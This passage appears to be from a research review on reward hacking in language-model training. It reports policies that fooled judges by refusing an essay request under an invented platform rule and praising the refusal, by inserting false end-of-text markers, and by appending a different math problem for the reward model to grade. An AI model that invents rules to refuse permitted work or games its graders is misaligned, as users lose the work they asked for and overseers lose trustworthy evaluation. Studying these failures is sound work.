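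Correcting a result for length can reverse it. This happened with the first policies trained with preference embeddings, but the later gain from General Preference Reinforcement Learning remained after the correction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective itself, which changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

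Even an unrelated judge and a correction for style can miss severe exploitation. Liu and colleagues read over 100 responses from an 8B Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, the policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge rated such responses highly, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

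The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's responses above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge did even better, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts after a correction for style, about level with OpenAI's o3. It inserted false end-of-text markers and added requirements to the user's request that its answer already met.

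A policy can exploit a generative reward model even when the task has a definite answer. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics learned to append a different problem to its solution. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while the policy's test accuracy fell almost to zero.
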